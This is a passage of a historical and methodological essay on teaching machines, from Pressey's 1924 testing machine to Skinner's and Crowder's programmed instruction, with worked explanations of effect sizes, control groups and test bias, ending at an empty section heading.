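# A century of teaching machines: what was promised, what was measured, and what it says about AI tutors

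## What a teaching machine is and how its effects are measured

A teaching machine is a device or program that presents material to a learner, takes the learner's response and indicates whether the response is right. Psychologists and engineers have built them since the 1920s. The early ones were mechanical, later ones were printed courses and computer programs, and the newest are tutors that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The hope behind them has changed much less than the technology. Few families or schools can pay for a private tutor who works with one pupil at that pupil's own pace, but a machine might do part of that work cheaply for everybody.

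People held this hope before teaching machines existed. In *Education, a first book* (1912), the American psychologist Edward Thorndike imagined a book whose second page would become visible only to a reader who had done what the first page directed. With such a book, Thorndike wrote, "much that now requires personal instruction could be managed by print." Thorndike also said that it would take a miracle of mechanical ingenuity. The book would have to check the reader's work, which until then had been a teacher's job.

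Almost a century later, the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn wrote in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* that computers had seemed capable of becoming untiring and economical alternatives to expert tutors ever since their invention, but that this dream had proved difficult to achieve. Audrey Watters, who writes on the history of education technology, thinks today's talk of automated and personalised classrooms repackages a very old fantasy, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Can the Classroom Ever Be Automated?* Whether that is fair depends on what the machines did and how much pupils learned from them, so it helps to define first what counts as a teaching machine and as evidence that one works.

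### What counts as a teaching machine

In 1988 the historian of psychology Ludy Benjamin defined a teaching machine as an automatic or self-controlling device that presents a unit of information, gives the learner some means of responding to it, and provides feedback about whether the response was correct. The definition at the top of this page follows his, which Watters quotes in Hack Education's *The First Teaching Machines* (2015). A textbook doesn't meet this definition because it only presents information, and a written examination doesn't because a person has to mark the responses.

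The spelling apparatus that Halcyon Skinner of Yonkers, New York, patented in 1866 is a good test of the definition because it nearly meets it. (He is not the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who patented a teaching machine in the 1950s.) The patent, *Improvement in apparatus for teaching spelling* (Google Patents), describes a case with two openings. One shows a picture printed on a band that winds between two rollers. The other shows a row of letters, one from each of several wheels on a single shaft. Each wheel has the alphabet and a blank around its rim, and a catch holds it still.

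To spell a word, the pupil turns a crank, which turns the shaft, and presses the key for the first wheel. The key draws back the catch and the wheel begins to revolve. When the right letter comes into view, the pupil releases the key, the catch drops, and the wheel stops. The pupil repeats this with the next wheel until the word is complete. A separate key frees all the wheels at once and returns them to their blanks.

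The apparatus shows a picture of, say, a horse and lets the pupil spell the word, but it cannot check the spelling. Nothing in the mechanism connects the picture in one opening with the letters in the other, so it holds H-O-S-R-E in place as firmly as the correct spelling. Benjamin therefore ruled that the device was not a teaching machine. To qualify, it would have needed to store the answer to each picture and compare the wheels against it. Without that, an adult still has to check the spelling, and the apparatus saves no teaching time.

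In 1913 the psychologist Herbert Aikins patented an "educational appliance" for pupils to use without a teacher present, in subjects from arithmetic to geography. Benjamin did not count it as a teaching machine because it was not automatic. The writer Ibert Mellan counted between 600 and 700 American patents on teaching and education from 1870 to 1936, but historians who call any one machine "the first" usually choose the device that the psychologist Sidney Pressey exhibited in 1924.

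That choice depends partly on the definition, as Hack Education points out. A. A. Lumsdaine, who co-edited a 1960 sourcebook on the subject, asked for more than Benjamin did, requiring continuous active responses from the student, feedback with minimal delay, and a pace set by each student. A machine that marked a whole class's answers overnight would meet Benjamin's definition but not Lumsdaine's. Benjamin's is more useful for comparing machines across a century because it includes those that handle speed and pacing badly as well as those that handle them well.

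### Help after a problem and help during it

Machines that meet the definition can give pupils very different amounts of help. VanLehn describes the difference in terms of a tutoring program's two loops, each a set of actions that repeats. The outer loop runs once for each task, such as an algebra problem, and mainly serves to choose a task that will help the student learn. The inner loop runs once for each step the student takes within the task, and it can offer feedback or a hint on that step.

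Take the equation 2.3x − 19.01 = 23.44, lightly adapted from one of VanLehn's examples. A student might write three lines:

2.3x = 23.44 + 19.01

2.3x = 42.45

x = 18.46

A program with only an outer loop waits for the last line, marks it right or wrong, and poses another problem. If the student had subtracted 19.01 in the first line instead of adding it, the program would mark the final answer wrong, and the student would have to find the mistake. A program with an inner loop can respond to the first line as soon as the student enters it.

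A program that comments on each step is much harder to build than one that marks only final answers. Marking final answers requires one stored number per problem, but commenting on steps requires the program to recognise every acceptable line, whichever route the student takes. Its designers also have to anticipate mistakes if it is to say anything specific about them. In VanLehn's example, a student ends with x = 18.45 because of a rounding error. The program can suggest checking the rounding if the designers have written that error into it; otherwise it can only report that something is wrong.

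Inner loops also differ in when they give feedback and hints. Andes, a physics tutor, immediately turns each step green or red but gives a hint only when the student clicks for one. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, a program for high-school classes, does much the same but adds an unrequested hint after two wrong steps in a row. SQL-Tutor, which teaches a language for querying databases, gives no feedback until the student submits the work and then comments on the steps. The inner loop can also use each step to update an estimate of what the student knows, which VanLehn calls a student model, and the outer loop can use that estimate to pick the next problem.

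*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher, 2016) uses VanLehn's distinction to separate two generations of software. Computer-assisted instruction has only the outer loop, while intelligent tutoring systems have both an outer and an inner loop. The distinction is less clear when a task has only one step. A machine that asks a multiple-choice question and marks it immediately gives feedback on everything the pupil entered, but it cannot help with the reasoning that led to the choice, because the pupil never entered that reasoning.

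### Comparing one group with another

Pupils usually know more after a term with a teaching machine. So do pupils who spend the term with a teacher and, to some extent, pupils who are just a few months older. Researchers can therefore learn very little about the machine from a before-and-after gain alone. They need a control group of similar pupils who take the same test but do not use the machine.

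The measured effect of a teaching machine depends heavily on what the control group does instead. Kulik and Fletcher cite an earlier review, by Saiying Steenbergen-Hu and Harris Cooper, of intelligent tutoring systems in colleges. Students with the software scored far above students who had received no instruction, moderately above students in conventional classes, and below students who had a human tutor. Each result is correct for its own comparison, but a headline with only the words "the software raised scores" could be based on either of the first two.

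The groups must also be alike to begin with. If a school compares pupils who volunteered for a new program with those who did not, the volunteers may be keener or better at the subject, and might have scored higher without the program. Researchers can address this with random assignment, which means letting chance decide which pupils, classes or schools get the program. Differences in keenness, family income and other traits, including those nobody thought to measure, then tend to balance out between the groups.

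The groups balance only on average, so their size matters. The smallest evaluation in Kulik and Fletcher's review had 24 students, twelve in each group. In a trial that small, a useless program would appear to raise or lower scores by 0.4 standard deviations or more about one time in three, just by chance. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread.) The largest evaluation had 9,840 students, and chance would very rarely produce a difference that large in a trial of that size.

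Few of the many reports on the subject contain a good comparison. Kulik and Fletcher found about 550 candidate reports and kept 50. Most of the rest had no usable comparison because they were planning documents, accounts of software development, case studies or studies of a single group. The reviewers also excluded studies that compared volunteers with non-volunteers, and studies whose groups differed by half a standard deviation or more before teaching began. Of the 50 they kept, only 13 clearly assigned participants at random. Another 32 used existing classes or groups, where differences between teachers or timetables can be mistaken for effects of the software.

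### Effect size

One study might report a gain of six marks on an algebra test and another a gain of two marks on a reading test. To compare them, researchers convert both to an effect size, usually written *d*:

*d* = (mean score of the treated group − mean score of the control group) / standard deviation of scores

If the treated group averages 56, the control group averages 50 and the standard deviation is 20, then *d* is 6/20, or 0.30. Researchers differ over whether to take the standard deviation from the control group alone or from both groups together. In the studies where Kulik and Fletcher could calculate it both ways, the choice changed the average *d* by only 0.05.

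An effect size is easier to picture as a change in rank. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.66 would raise the median pupil from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 75th.

| Effect size | Where the median pupil ends up | Pupils overtaken, in a control group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 53rd percentile | 3 |
| 0.30 | 62nd percentile | 12 |
| 0.66 | 75th percentile | 25 |
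| 1.0 | 84th percentile | 34 |
| 2.0 | 98th percentile | 48 |

The figure of 0.66 is the median result across Kulik and Fletcher's 50 evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems. The psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed an effect of 2.0 for human tutoring in 1984. In the table, a result of 0.07 moves a pupil past three classmates in a hundred, while a result of 0.66 moves a pupil past twenty-five, so the two should not both be called a "positive effect" without further comment.

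The conversion holds only for a pupil who starts at the 50th percentile. The same 0.66 would move a pupil from the 16th percentile to about the 37th, and one from the 84th to about the 95th. The value of *d* depends on the spread of scores as well as on how much pupils learn, because the gain is divided by the standard deviation. A gain of five marks gives a *d* of 0.5 in a selective class where the standard deviation is 10, but 0.25 across a mixed district where it is 20.

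As a rule of thumb, the statistician Jacob Cohen called an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research, treats effects of 0.25 or more as substantively important. These thresholds don't account for cost. A program that adds 0.07 for a few dollars per pupil could be a better purchase than one that adds 0.30 for several hundred.

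### Who wrote the test

Every effect size also depends on the test used to measure it. A developer-made test is written by the people who built or studied the program, and it usually follows the program's content closely. A standardised test is a published or official test, such as a state examination, written without reference to the program.

Measured effects can be much larger on developer-made tests than on standardised ones. Kulik and Fletcher separate studies that used "local" tests, most of them developer-made, from studies that used standardised tests. The average effect was 0.73 in the 38 studies with local tests and 0.13 in the nine with standardised tests. On the table's scale, these averages correspond to the 77th and 55th percentiles.

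The second number may understate what pupils learned. A program may teach them to solve long algebra problems very well, but a multiple-choice test covering a whole year's mathematics may barely measure that skill. The first number may overstate what they learned, because a test that closely resembles the practice exercises rewards familiarity with them, and a school wants its pupils to manage problems in other forms too. Kulik and Fletcher excluded the worst cases, where test questions had appeared in the teaching materials. Some of the gap may also come from the setting, since the studies with standardised tests were mostly large trials of one algebra program in American schools.

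### Being offered a program and using it

Schools can give pupils a program but cannot guarantee that they will use it, so a trial can produce two quite different results, both valid. The effect of assignment is the average gain among everyone offered the program, including those who never opened it, and the effect on users is the gain among those who used it.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. A school has 200 pupils and picks 100 at random to receive a mathematics program. Only 20 of them use it, all strong pupils who would have averaged 62 on the final test without it. The program raises their average to 72. The other 80 ignore it and average 52. The control group has the same mixture of pupils and averages 54. The standard deviation of the scores is 20.

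| Comparison | Difference in marks | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 offered the program, against the control group | 56 − 54 = 2 | 0.10 |
| The 20 users, against their own scores had they not used it | 72 − 62 = 10 | 0.50 |
| The 20 users, against the control group | 72 − 54 = 18 | 0.90 |
| The 20 users, against the 80 who ignored it | 72 − 52 = 20 | 1.00 |

The first row is the effect of assignment and the second is the true effect on users. The last two rows are mistaken estimates of the program's effect because they include an advantage that the 20 pupils already had. The mistake is tempting because a company can compute the fourth row from its own usage records without running a trial.

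Nobody can observe the second row directly, since no pupil both uses the program and does without it, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate that row. The offer raised the average by 2 marks and only one pupil in five took it up, so the estimated gain per user is 2 divided by 0.2, or 10 marks. This estimate is valid only if the offer had no effect on pupils who ignored it and nobody in the control group used the program.

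A school deciding whether to buy the program should look first at the 2-mark gain, because that is what it would get if its pupils behaved like those in the trial. The 10-mark gain matters to the program's designers because it suggests that the lessons work for pupils who do them and that the problem is getting pupils to start. But that gain comes from 20 strong pupils who chose to use the program, and the trial provides no evidence about what the other 80 would have gained from it.

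## Immediate feedback: Pressey's testing machine, 1924 to 1932

Sidney Pressey, who taught psychology at Ohio State University, came to teaching machines from the testing business. According to *Teaching Machines* (Watters, 2021), he and his wife, Luella Cole, had 47 standardised tests on the market. Schools bought these tests by the million, and someone had to mark them. Pressey sketched a marking machine in 1915, later built a prototype from typewriter parts, and showed it at the American Psychological Association's meeting in Washington at the end of 1924.

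### How the machine worked

The machine was about the size of a portable typewriter. The teacher fed a sheet of questions onto a drum, and one multiple-choice question appeared in a small window. Pressey's 1926 paper, which Hack Education quotes at length, gives an example question about which colony James Oglethorpe founded to help poor debtors from England, with the choices (1) Connecticut, (2) Delaware, (3) Maryland and (4) Georgia. The student answered by pressing one of four keys. Each press brought up the next question, and a counter at the back recorded the number of right answers, so the teacher only had to read the score when the student finished.

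A small lever at the back turned the testing machine into a teaching machine. With the lever raised, the drum did not move until the student pressed the right key. A student who chose Delaware saw the Oglethorpe question still in the window, knew at once that the answer was wrong, and tried again. The counter now recorded every try, so a student who finished 30 questions with 42 on the counter had made 12 mistakes. Pressey thought this setting was far more valuable than the testing one, because students otherwise waited days for a corrected paper. He also designed an optional attachment that dispensed candy for right answers.

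Unlike the spelling apparatus of 1866, Pressey's machine stored the right answers. The version that went on sale stored them as holes in a key sheet of heavy paper, which had to line up exactly with the student's answer sheet.

The machine gave no explanations, though. A student who had never heard of Oglethorpe could still get past the question by trying the keys in turn, which takes two and a half presses on average. A student could get through thirty questions this way in about 75 presses, without thinking about the answers.

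### The drill machine of 1927

In May 1927 Pressey published a second paper, on a machine for drill. According to *The Teaching Machine as a Study Aid at the College Level* (Cragun, 1961), the main change was that the machine could drop a question once the student had answered it correctly twice in a row.

This rule shifts practice towards the hard questions. Suppose a student goes through the same ten questions several times, and only a correct first press counts as a right answer. The student knows six answers from the start, learns two more after one mistake each, and the last two after three mistakes each.

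| Run | Six known questions | Two learned after one mistake | Two learned after three mistakes | Questions shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All runs | 12 | 6 | 10 | 28 |

The rule cuts five runs from 50 questions, 30 of them on things the student already knew, to 28. It also raises the share of practice spent on the two hardest questions from 20% to 36%. In VanLehn's terms, this is a simple outer loop, because the student's earlier answers affect which question comes next.

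Pressey justified the design with Edward Thorndike's laws of learning. The law of recency is that people best recall what they did last. Only the right key moved the drum on, so the student's last response to each question was always correct. The law of exercise is that repetition strengthens a response, and every run added another press of the right key. The law of effect is that people tend to repeat what brings a satisfying result. Candy could supply that, but the movement of the drum may have been enough. Stephen Petrina, a professor of media and technology studies quoted in Atlas Obscura's *Objects of Intrigue*, says educators who tried the machine at exhibitions got "something of a psychological thrill" from hitting the right key.

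However, none of the three laws distinguishes learning that Oglethorpe founded Georgia from learning to press key 4. A student who remembers only the key's position will answer correctly on the next two runs, and the machine will drop the question.

### An "industrial revolution" in education

Pressey was often bored at school because he could learn the material faster than his teachers presented it, according to Ohio State University's *Sidney L Pressey, Psychology*. A machine would let each student set the pace. But in his papers of 1926 and 1932, Pressey emphasised saving labour more than self-pacing. In 1926 he wrote that machines would lift "the burden of paper work and routine drill" from the teacher, who would then have time to develop pupils' enthusiasm and clear thinking.

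Pressey supported this with figures from his own department. Its first course in educational psychology gave a short quiz every week, and marking each one took about five hours per section. The course averaged five sections a quarter, four quarters a year, so marking took about 1,000 hours a year, or five months of one person's full-time work. He estimated that 35 machines would save practically all of that time.

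By 1932 Pressey's language had become grander. He wrote that education was the one major activity in the country still in "a crude handicraft stage" and that it "should use quantity production methods." He thought an "industrial revolution" might be coming, and that the Depression might help by forcing schools to think about efficiency. He denied that this meant mechanising education in any unfortunate sense, and said teachers would be free of drudgery and could do "more real teaching."

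Watters objects that Pressey overlooked how far his own profession had created the drudgery by promoting standardised tests. Petrina, in a passage that Hack Education reproduces, goes further and says that the effect of automation was "control and standardization." One episode supports this claim. When customers had trouble with the key sheets, the manufacturer proposed to supply ready-punched ones with four fixed patterns of answers for true-false tests, so teachers would have had to write their questions to fit the answers. These objections don't affect Pressey's calculation, though, because 1,000 hours of marking is a real burden for a department that is going to give weekly quizzes anyway.

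### What students learned

To save labour, the machine only had to mark tests accurately. Lyle Addie, one of Pressey's graduate students, checked this in 1930 by comparing tests taken on the machine with tests taken on paper. He found the machine tests "substantially as reliable" as the paper ones and concluded that both measured substantially the same thing.

The results for learning were less encouraging. In the mid-1950s Pressey described them in a letter to B. F. Skinner, who was then developing his own teaching machine. Pressey wrote that students learned very rapidly over successive runs, and that everything looked promising at first. But when he repeated some of the material word for word a week later, in a slightly different context, students remembered very little. When he also rephrased it, "almost nothing seemed retained." The letter, which Watters prints, contains no figures and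 relies partly on memories more than twenty years old. But Pressey was admitting a weakness in his own machine, which makes his account easier to believe.

Researchers later tested immediate feedback with a cheaper device, the punchboard, which Pressey also helped develop. In one version, the student answers a multiple-choice question by pushing a pencil through one of four holes in a card. The pencil goes in deep if the answer is right and barely breaks the paper if it is wrong. Cragun reviewed several of these studies and found mixed results.

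In the most encouraging study, Angell gave two groups of first-year chemistry students the same three quizzes during the term. One group used punchboards and learned each result immediately. The other learned its results the next day, when both groups discussed the quiz in detail. The punchboard group made significantly greater gains on the final examination, which covered the whole course. This is good evidence that the speed of feedback mattered, since both groups eventually got their results and the discussion.

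Another researcher, Freeman, found less benefit from immediate feedback. In one experiment, students took two examinations about four weeks apart with immediate feedback, while a matched group got none. The feedback made no difference on the final test, even on the items it had covered. In a separate experiment, Freeman gave the same test again after two days, and the group with feedback improved by five points, compared with 0.15 for the control group. Freeman also found that feedback on multiple-choice items improved students' scores on such items but made no significant difference when they had to write the answers themselves.

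Freeman's results fit Pressey's letter fairly well. Feedback helped when the same questions were repeated soon, but the benefit shrank or disappeared when the delay was longer or the form of the question changed. Angell's chemistry students did better than this pattern would suggest, perhaps because their quizzes were part of a taught course and each was followed by a discussion. Pressey similarly told Skinner that retention had seemed worthwhile only when the devices were part of a "total system of instruction." In his punchboard study, students who took self-instructional tests throughout the term did substantially better than those without the device, but those who used it unsystematically gained much less. If students chose how regularly to use it, differences in motivation may explain some of the gap between regular and unsystematic users.

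### The Welch machine

Pressey had little of this evidence when he tried to sell the machine. He started writing to manufacturers in December 1925 and received almost twenty rejections over three years. The president of Underwood Typewriter could not see why a typewriter company would want it. A. G. Watson of the Marietta Apparatus Company liked the idea and thought relief from marking would be its biggest selling point, but had no money to build it.

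In January 1929 Pressey signed an initial agreement with the W. M. Welch Manufacturing Company of Chicago, which sold furniture and laboratory supplies to schools. He wanted the machine to sell for $5, but by May Welch was advertising it at "not over $15". By the autumn Welch's tools were costing far more than it had estimated, and it calculated that it would have to sell 250 machines to break even. Meanwhile, Pressey kept sending changes to springs, levers and ratchets. The stock market crashed in October. Pressey collapsed soon afterwards and spent eight months in and out of a sanitarium.

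Welch shipped the first 100 machines in April 1930, including thirty to Pressey's university. Buyers soon found that if the key sheet was slightly out of line, the machine recorded answers wrongly or not at all. Pressey had noticed the fault in a sample the previous November, but Welch had been reluctant to pay for changes. At the end of October 1930, with 127 machines sold and 69 in stock, Welch stopped production. Pressey put sales at 160 in an angry letter that he may never have sent, and Marketplace's *1924* (2014) also gives 160 sold, out of 250 made. Both totals are well below the sales needed to break even.

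Pressey wrote to slot-machine makers, General Motors and IBM, without success. In the 1932 paper that predicted an industrial revolution in education, he announced that he was "regretfully dropping further work on these problems." He had found "from bitter experience" that one person could accomplish relatively little, and he hoped others would carry on.

### Why it failed

Skinner (1958), in *Teaching Machines*, gave two reasons why Pressey's machines did not catch on. The first was "cultural inertia", meaning that the world of education was not ready for them. The second was that they were designed mainly to test rather than to teach. Students were supposed to learn the material elsewhere, then use the machines to confirm right answers and weaken wrong ones. The MIT Press Reader instead attributes the failure to the Great Depression.

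The Depression hurt the machine's chances. Local tax revenues fell, districts laid off teachers, and some teachers worked without pay. A machine that saves teachers' time has little appeal to a district that can't afford all its teachers. In August 1931 Medard Welch, the company's sales manager, told Pressey that schools had tightened their spending. But the Depression can't explain the fault in the key sheet, the rejections of 1926 to 1928, when business was good, or the $15 price, which Welch announced five months before the crash.

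The price was itself a serious obstacle. American schools spent $29.27 a year on each student in 1930, so one machine cost about as much as half a year's schooling for one child. The 35 machines in Pressey's example would have cost $525, as much as teaching 18 children for a year. A department would have recovered that in the first year only if it valued time spent marking at more than 52 cents an hour. Pressey had complained in 1926 that schools ignored their inefficiency because "a teacher's time is cheap," but this also gave them a good reason not to buy his machine.

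Cultural inertia is harder to assess. Medard Welch, who had long experience of selling to schools, said in 1929 that teachers strongly resisted changes to their methods. But schools in the 1920s were buying standardised tests, workbooks and flash cards, and some were taking up film and radio. Pressey's test blanks cost $1.25 a hundred, so a school could buy 1,200 of them for the price of one machine. It is also unclear how many schoolteachers were ever offered the machine. Pressey showed it to the National Education Association in 1930, but the big mailings went to psychologists, education researchers and teachers at colleges and teacher-training schools. Pressey thought a well-made machine could have sold three times as many to psychological laboratories alone.

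Skinner's point about testing describes the machine accurately, and Pressey's letter about retention supports it, but it is a weak explanation for the poor sales. The complaints in Pressey's correspondence with Welch were about misaligned paper, and there is no sign that buyers gave up because students had forgotten the material a week later. Skinner also had his own machine to promote, and both of his explanations implied that a better design would succeed in a more receptive decade. Most likely, the machine sold poorly because it was too expensive and unreliable, and the Depression then removed whatever chance Pressey and Welch had of fixing it.

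## Small steps in a fixed order: Skinner, Crowder and programmed instruction

In the autumn of 1953 the Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner sat in on his daughter's fourth-grade mathematics class in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The pupils were doing arithmetic problems from the blackboard while the teacher walked up and down the rows, pointing out mistakes. Watters writes in *The Engineered Student* that Skinner saw two faults in the lesson. Most pupils would not know whether their answers were right until the teacher returned their papers the next day. They also had to work at the same pace, so some fidgeted because they had finished and others because they couldn't.

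Skinner built his first machine within days, a wooden box that took a card with an arithmetic problem on it. The pupil moved two levers to set a two-digit answer, and a light appeared if it was right. In a later prototype, the pupil set the answer and then turned a knob, which moved freely and rang a bell only if the answer was right.

These boxes did much the same as Pressey's machine, except that the pupil composed the answer instead of choosing it. Skinner's larger contribution over the next few years was a new kind of lesson, called programmed instruction. He divided a subject into a long series of frames in a fixed order, each with a little information and a question. The lesson could be presented by a machine or in a book.

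### Why the steps had to be small

Skinner's theory of learning centred on reinforcement, any consequence that makes an animal or person more likely to repeat what they have just done. He had taught pigeons, one step at a time, to peck a ball back and forth across a small table by giving them corn for each correct response. He thought children could learn arithmetic in much the same way, with the satisfaction of being right as the reward.

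In March 1954 Skinner told a conference at the University of Pittsburgh that a child would need about 25,000 reinforcements to learn the subject, a figure he later admitted was a guess. No teacher could supply that many to every child in a class. "As a mere reinforcing mechanism, the teacher is out of date," he said. A professor of education in the audience muttered to a colleague that Skinner was kidding.

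If being right is the reward, pupils have to be right most of the time. In his 1958 article, Skinner therefore called for steps so small that the student could always take them, each leading a little closer to full competence. Time magazine reported in 1961 that he aimed for an error rate of only about 5%. When students made more errors than that, he blamed the program and rewrote it.

Skinner's best-known example teaches a third- or fourth-grade pupil to spell *manufacture* in six frames. The pupil fills the gaps by moving lettered sliders.

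| Frame | What the pupil sees | What the pupil supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A definition, the sentence "Chair factories manufacture chairs", and an instruction to copy the word | manufacture |
| 2 | manu _ _ _ _ ure, with a hint that the missing part is like part of *factory* | fact |
| 3 | _ _ _ _ facture, with a hint that the missing part is like part of *manual* | manu |
| 4 | m _ nuf _ cture, with a note that the same letter fills both gaps | a |
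| 5 | man _ fact _ re, with the same note | u |
| 6 | The sentence from frame 1, with the whole word missing | manufacture |

The pupil begins by copying the word, then in frames 2 and 3 has to work out which part of a related word to copy. Frame 4 is the first with nothing to copy, but one letter must fit two gaps, so a wrong letter looks wrong in both places. Frame 6 gives no help, yet Skinner expected even a poor student to get it right, probably without having made a mistake on the way. One weakness of the example is that the final *r* and *e* remain in view from frame 2 to frame 5, so a pupil who is unsure of the ending gets no practice at it.

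Skinner called this gradual removal of prompts "vanishing". To teach four lines of a poem, he first showed each line with a few unimportant letters missing, then showed the lines again with more and more letters missing. After 20 to 24 frames, the student could write out all four lines unaided. With a map or an anatomical drawing, he removed the labels bit by bit.

Wording also helped to prevent errors. In one frame of a physics program, students fill in the word "light" after "heat and" in a sentence about what a glowing wire gives off. The words "heat and" are there because a student might otherwise write "heat", which would be true but not the answer the program needed.

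When a student makes few errors, feedback provides very little new information. A student who works through 1,400 frames with a 5% error rate learns 70 times that an answer was wrong and 1,330 times that it was right. The value of this feedback depends mainly on whether being right is still rewarding after a thousand correct answers.

### The disk machine

Skinner's machines for young children compared the position of the sliders with a stored code and moved on only when the two matched. Older students wrote words and phrases, which a mechanical device of the 1950s could not read, so his machine for them had them mark their own answers.

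The student puts a 12-inch disk with 30 frames into the machine and locks the lid. One frame shows through a window, except for a corner that holds the answer. The student writes a response on a strip of paper, which shows through a second opening, then lifts a lever. The lever uncovers the correct answer and slides the written response under a transparent cover, where the student can read it but not change it.

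If the two agree, the student pushes the lever sideways. This punches a hole in the paper beside the response and sets the machine to skip that frame on the next turn of the disk. Returning the lever brings up the next frame, whether or not the response was right. On the second turn, only the missed frames appear. The student has finished when the disk revolves without stopping.

Students could cheat by pushing the lever sideways after a wrong answer, but the strip recorded what they had written. An honest student had to answer each missed frame again, because a student who saw the mistake when the machine revealed the correct answer might still be unable to produce that answer later.

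Skinner set up ten of these machines in a room at Harvard and used them for part of a course on human behaviour. Nearly 200 students completed 48 disks, or about 1,400 frames, which covered the same material as some 200 pages of the textbook. The median student took 14½ hours, or about 37 seconds a frame. Most students worked for an hour or more with little effort, though they often felt tired afterwards. They said they had learned more in less time than in the usual way. However, Skinner did not examine them on the machine's material, and they also had to study the overlapping textbook, so this trial can't show how much they learned from the disks.

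Skinner's machine put one author in contact with any number of students. He did not think the machine itself taught anyone, but he thought its effect on each student was "surprisingly like that of a private tutor." Like a tutor, it kept the student constantly busy, let the student work at a comfortable speed and responded immediately. But a tutor who sees a wrong answer can ask how the student arrived at it, whereas Skinner's disk showed every student the same correct answer, whatever their mistake.

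### Crowder's branches

Norman Crowder, a psychologist who had taught Air Force technicians to find faults in bombsights, built a machine that responded to particular mistakes. In his programs, a student reads a longer passage than in Skinner's, often a paragraph or more, and then answers a multiple-choice question. The right answer leads to new material. Each wrong answer leads to a frame that explains the error, sometimes with a mild reproach such as "Come, come now", and the student tries again. People called this method "branching" and Skinner's "linear".

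Suppose a program asks for the sum of 1/2 and 1/3 and offers 5/6, 2/5 and 1/6. A student who picks 2/5 has probably added the tops and the bottoms of the fractions, and the next frame can explain why that doesn't work. A student who picks 1/6 has probably multiplied, and needs a different explanation. This is close to the help given in VanLehn's inner loop, although Crowder's programs could respond only to the student's final choice. His method also requires much more writing, because 1,000 questions with two wrong answers each need up to 2,000 explanations.

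Skinner objected to multiple choice for two reasons. He wanted students to recall an answer, not just recognise it, and he thought plausible wrong answers would strengthen the mistakes a lesson was meant to prevent. Freeman's finding that feedback on multiple-choice items did not significantly improve students' written answers gives some support to the first reason. Crowder and his followers replied that students make mistakes in any kind of teaching, and that a tutor's job is to correct them.

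*The Mathematics Teacher Shortage, Class Size and Programmed Learning* (Maltby, 1964) describes an experiment in which A. Roe compared the two methods directly, randomly assigning more than ninety students to linear, forward-branching or backward-branching versions of a 93-item statistics program. Students learned as much from the linear version as from the forward-branching one and took the same time. Those using the backward-branching version took longer and learned less. A program this short cannot settle which method would work better over a year, but the results gave little support to either Skinner's concern about wrong answers or Crowder's belief in explaining them.

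### Writing the frames

Both methods required somebody to write a great many frames. Skinner estimated that spelling would take five or six frames per word, so four grades of spelling, or about 4,000 words, might need 20,000 to 25,000 frames. Three or four grades of arithmetic would need the same number. He thought fifteen minutes a day on each subject would be enough. With 180 school days a year, a pupil would have to answer one spelling frame about every 26 to 32 seconds, which seems feasible for frames as short as those in the table.

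Skinner thought textbooks were little help to people writing programs, because textbooks can leave confusing passages for a teacher to clear up. A program's writer began by listing the terms, facts and laws of a subject, then put them in order and spread them over the frames so that earlier ideas kept returning in later lessons. When students tried the program, their paper strips showed which frames had caused errors, a kind of detail textbook writers rarely get. Skinner found that one or two revisions, based on a few dozen responses, improved a program greatly.

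Susan Meyer, later Susan Markle, helped Skinner prepare his arithmetic material. She also wrote and informally tested her own programs in remedial reading and vocabulary for junior high schools. Molenda (2008), in *Programmed Instruction*, cites her later work for the idea that the valuable part of programmed instruction was the process of designing it, which meant stating what students should be able to do, testing the lesson on them, and revising it until they could.

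Other authors made the method more systematic. In *Programming for Automated Instruction*, Mechner describes breaking a subject down on index cards of four colours, from red for the main headings to blue for the smallest ideas, and introducing a new blue idea every five to ten frames. Mechner used a punched card as a stencil to space the review questions on each idea, with six patterns that made them less frequent at different rates. In the slowest pattern, for difficult ideas, the frequency of review at each step was 0.96 times that of the step before, so it halved after about 17 steps. In the fastest, for easy ideas, the ratio was 0.76, and the frequency halved in fewer than three steps.

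Mechner also saw a serious weakness in judging frames by their error rate. He gave the example "Cows are mammals. Cows are ____." A student can fill the blank by copying the word from the first sentence, and could do so equally well if that sentence were nonsense. Asking "What are cows?" is only slightly better, because the student must at least read the question. Mechner warned that a student could finish an entire program without making an error or learning anything about the subject. An author who revises frames until 95% of the answers are right may therefore have made the answers easier to copy rather than the lesson clearer.

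All this work was expensive. In 1961 Time put the cost of a tested, year-long course at up to $75,000. At that price, a course cost $75 per pupil if 1,000 pupils used it, but $1 if 75,000 did. Programmed instruction could therefore be very cheap per pupil, but only if many schools bought the same course.

### Algebra in Roanoke

The psychologist Allen Calvin ran the experiment that attracted the most attention, in Roanoke, Virginia, in 1960. Thirty-four eighth-graders used a program to work through a one-year algebra course, for 50 minutes a day and without homework. They finished in six months, and 41% of them tested at ninth-grade level or better. When Calvin retested 25 of them the following year, they averaged at least 90% of their first scores, and he called the results "truly striking".

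The speed is impressive, and the retest gives some evidence that students remembered what they had learned, which Pressey's machine had lacked. But the experiment had no control group, so nobody knows how the same 34 pupils would have done with a good teacher and six months of algebra. Maltby, a mathematics teacher, pointed out that the pupils who did well could simply have been the brightest, in which case the program might not have made any difference.

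The figures are a little uncertain. Time gives 41%, but Maltby gives 43% and describes it as the share of pupils who beat the ninth-grade average in a national examination. Fourteen pupils out of 34 is 41% and fifteen is 44%, so the 43% must be based on a different number of pupils. On either figure, more than half the class fell short of the average ninth-grader, though its pupils were a year younger and had spent less time on the course.

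The retest is also hard to interpret. Nine of the original pupils did not take it, and those who had found algebra difficult may have been more likely to miss it. The others had more schooling in the meantime, some of which may have refreshed their algebra.

Roanoke extended the project with materials from Encyclopaedia Britannica Films, which sold programmed courses and so had a commercial interest in good results. When Maltby was writing in 1964, the full report had already missed one publication date. The company had published glossy case histories from schools, and in all but one a teacher had helped the students. One teacher of the programmed algebra course wrote that it needed "a strong teacher" with a wide background in mathematics. If that was typical, the program could not make up for a shortage of mathematics teachers.

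### What controlled comparisons found

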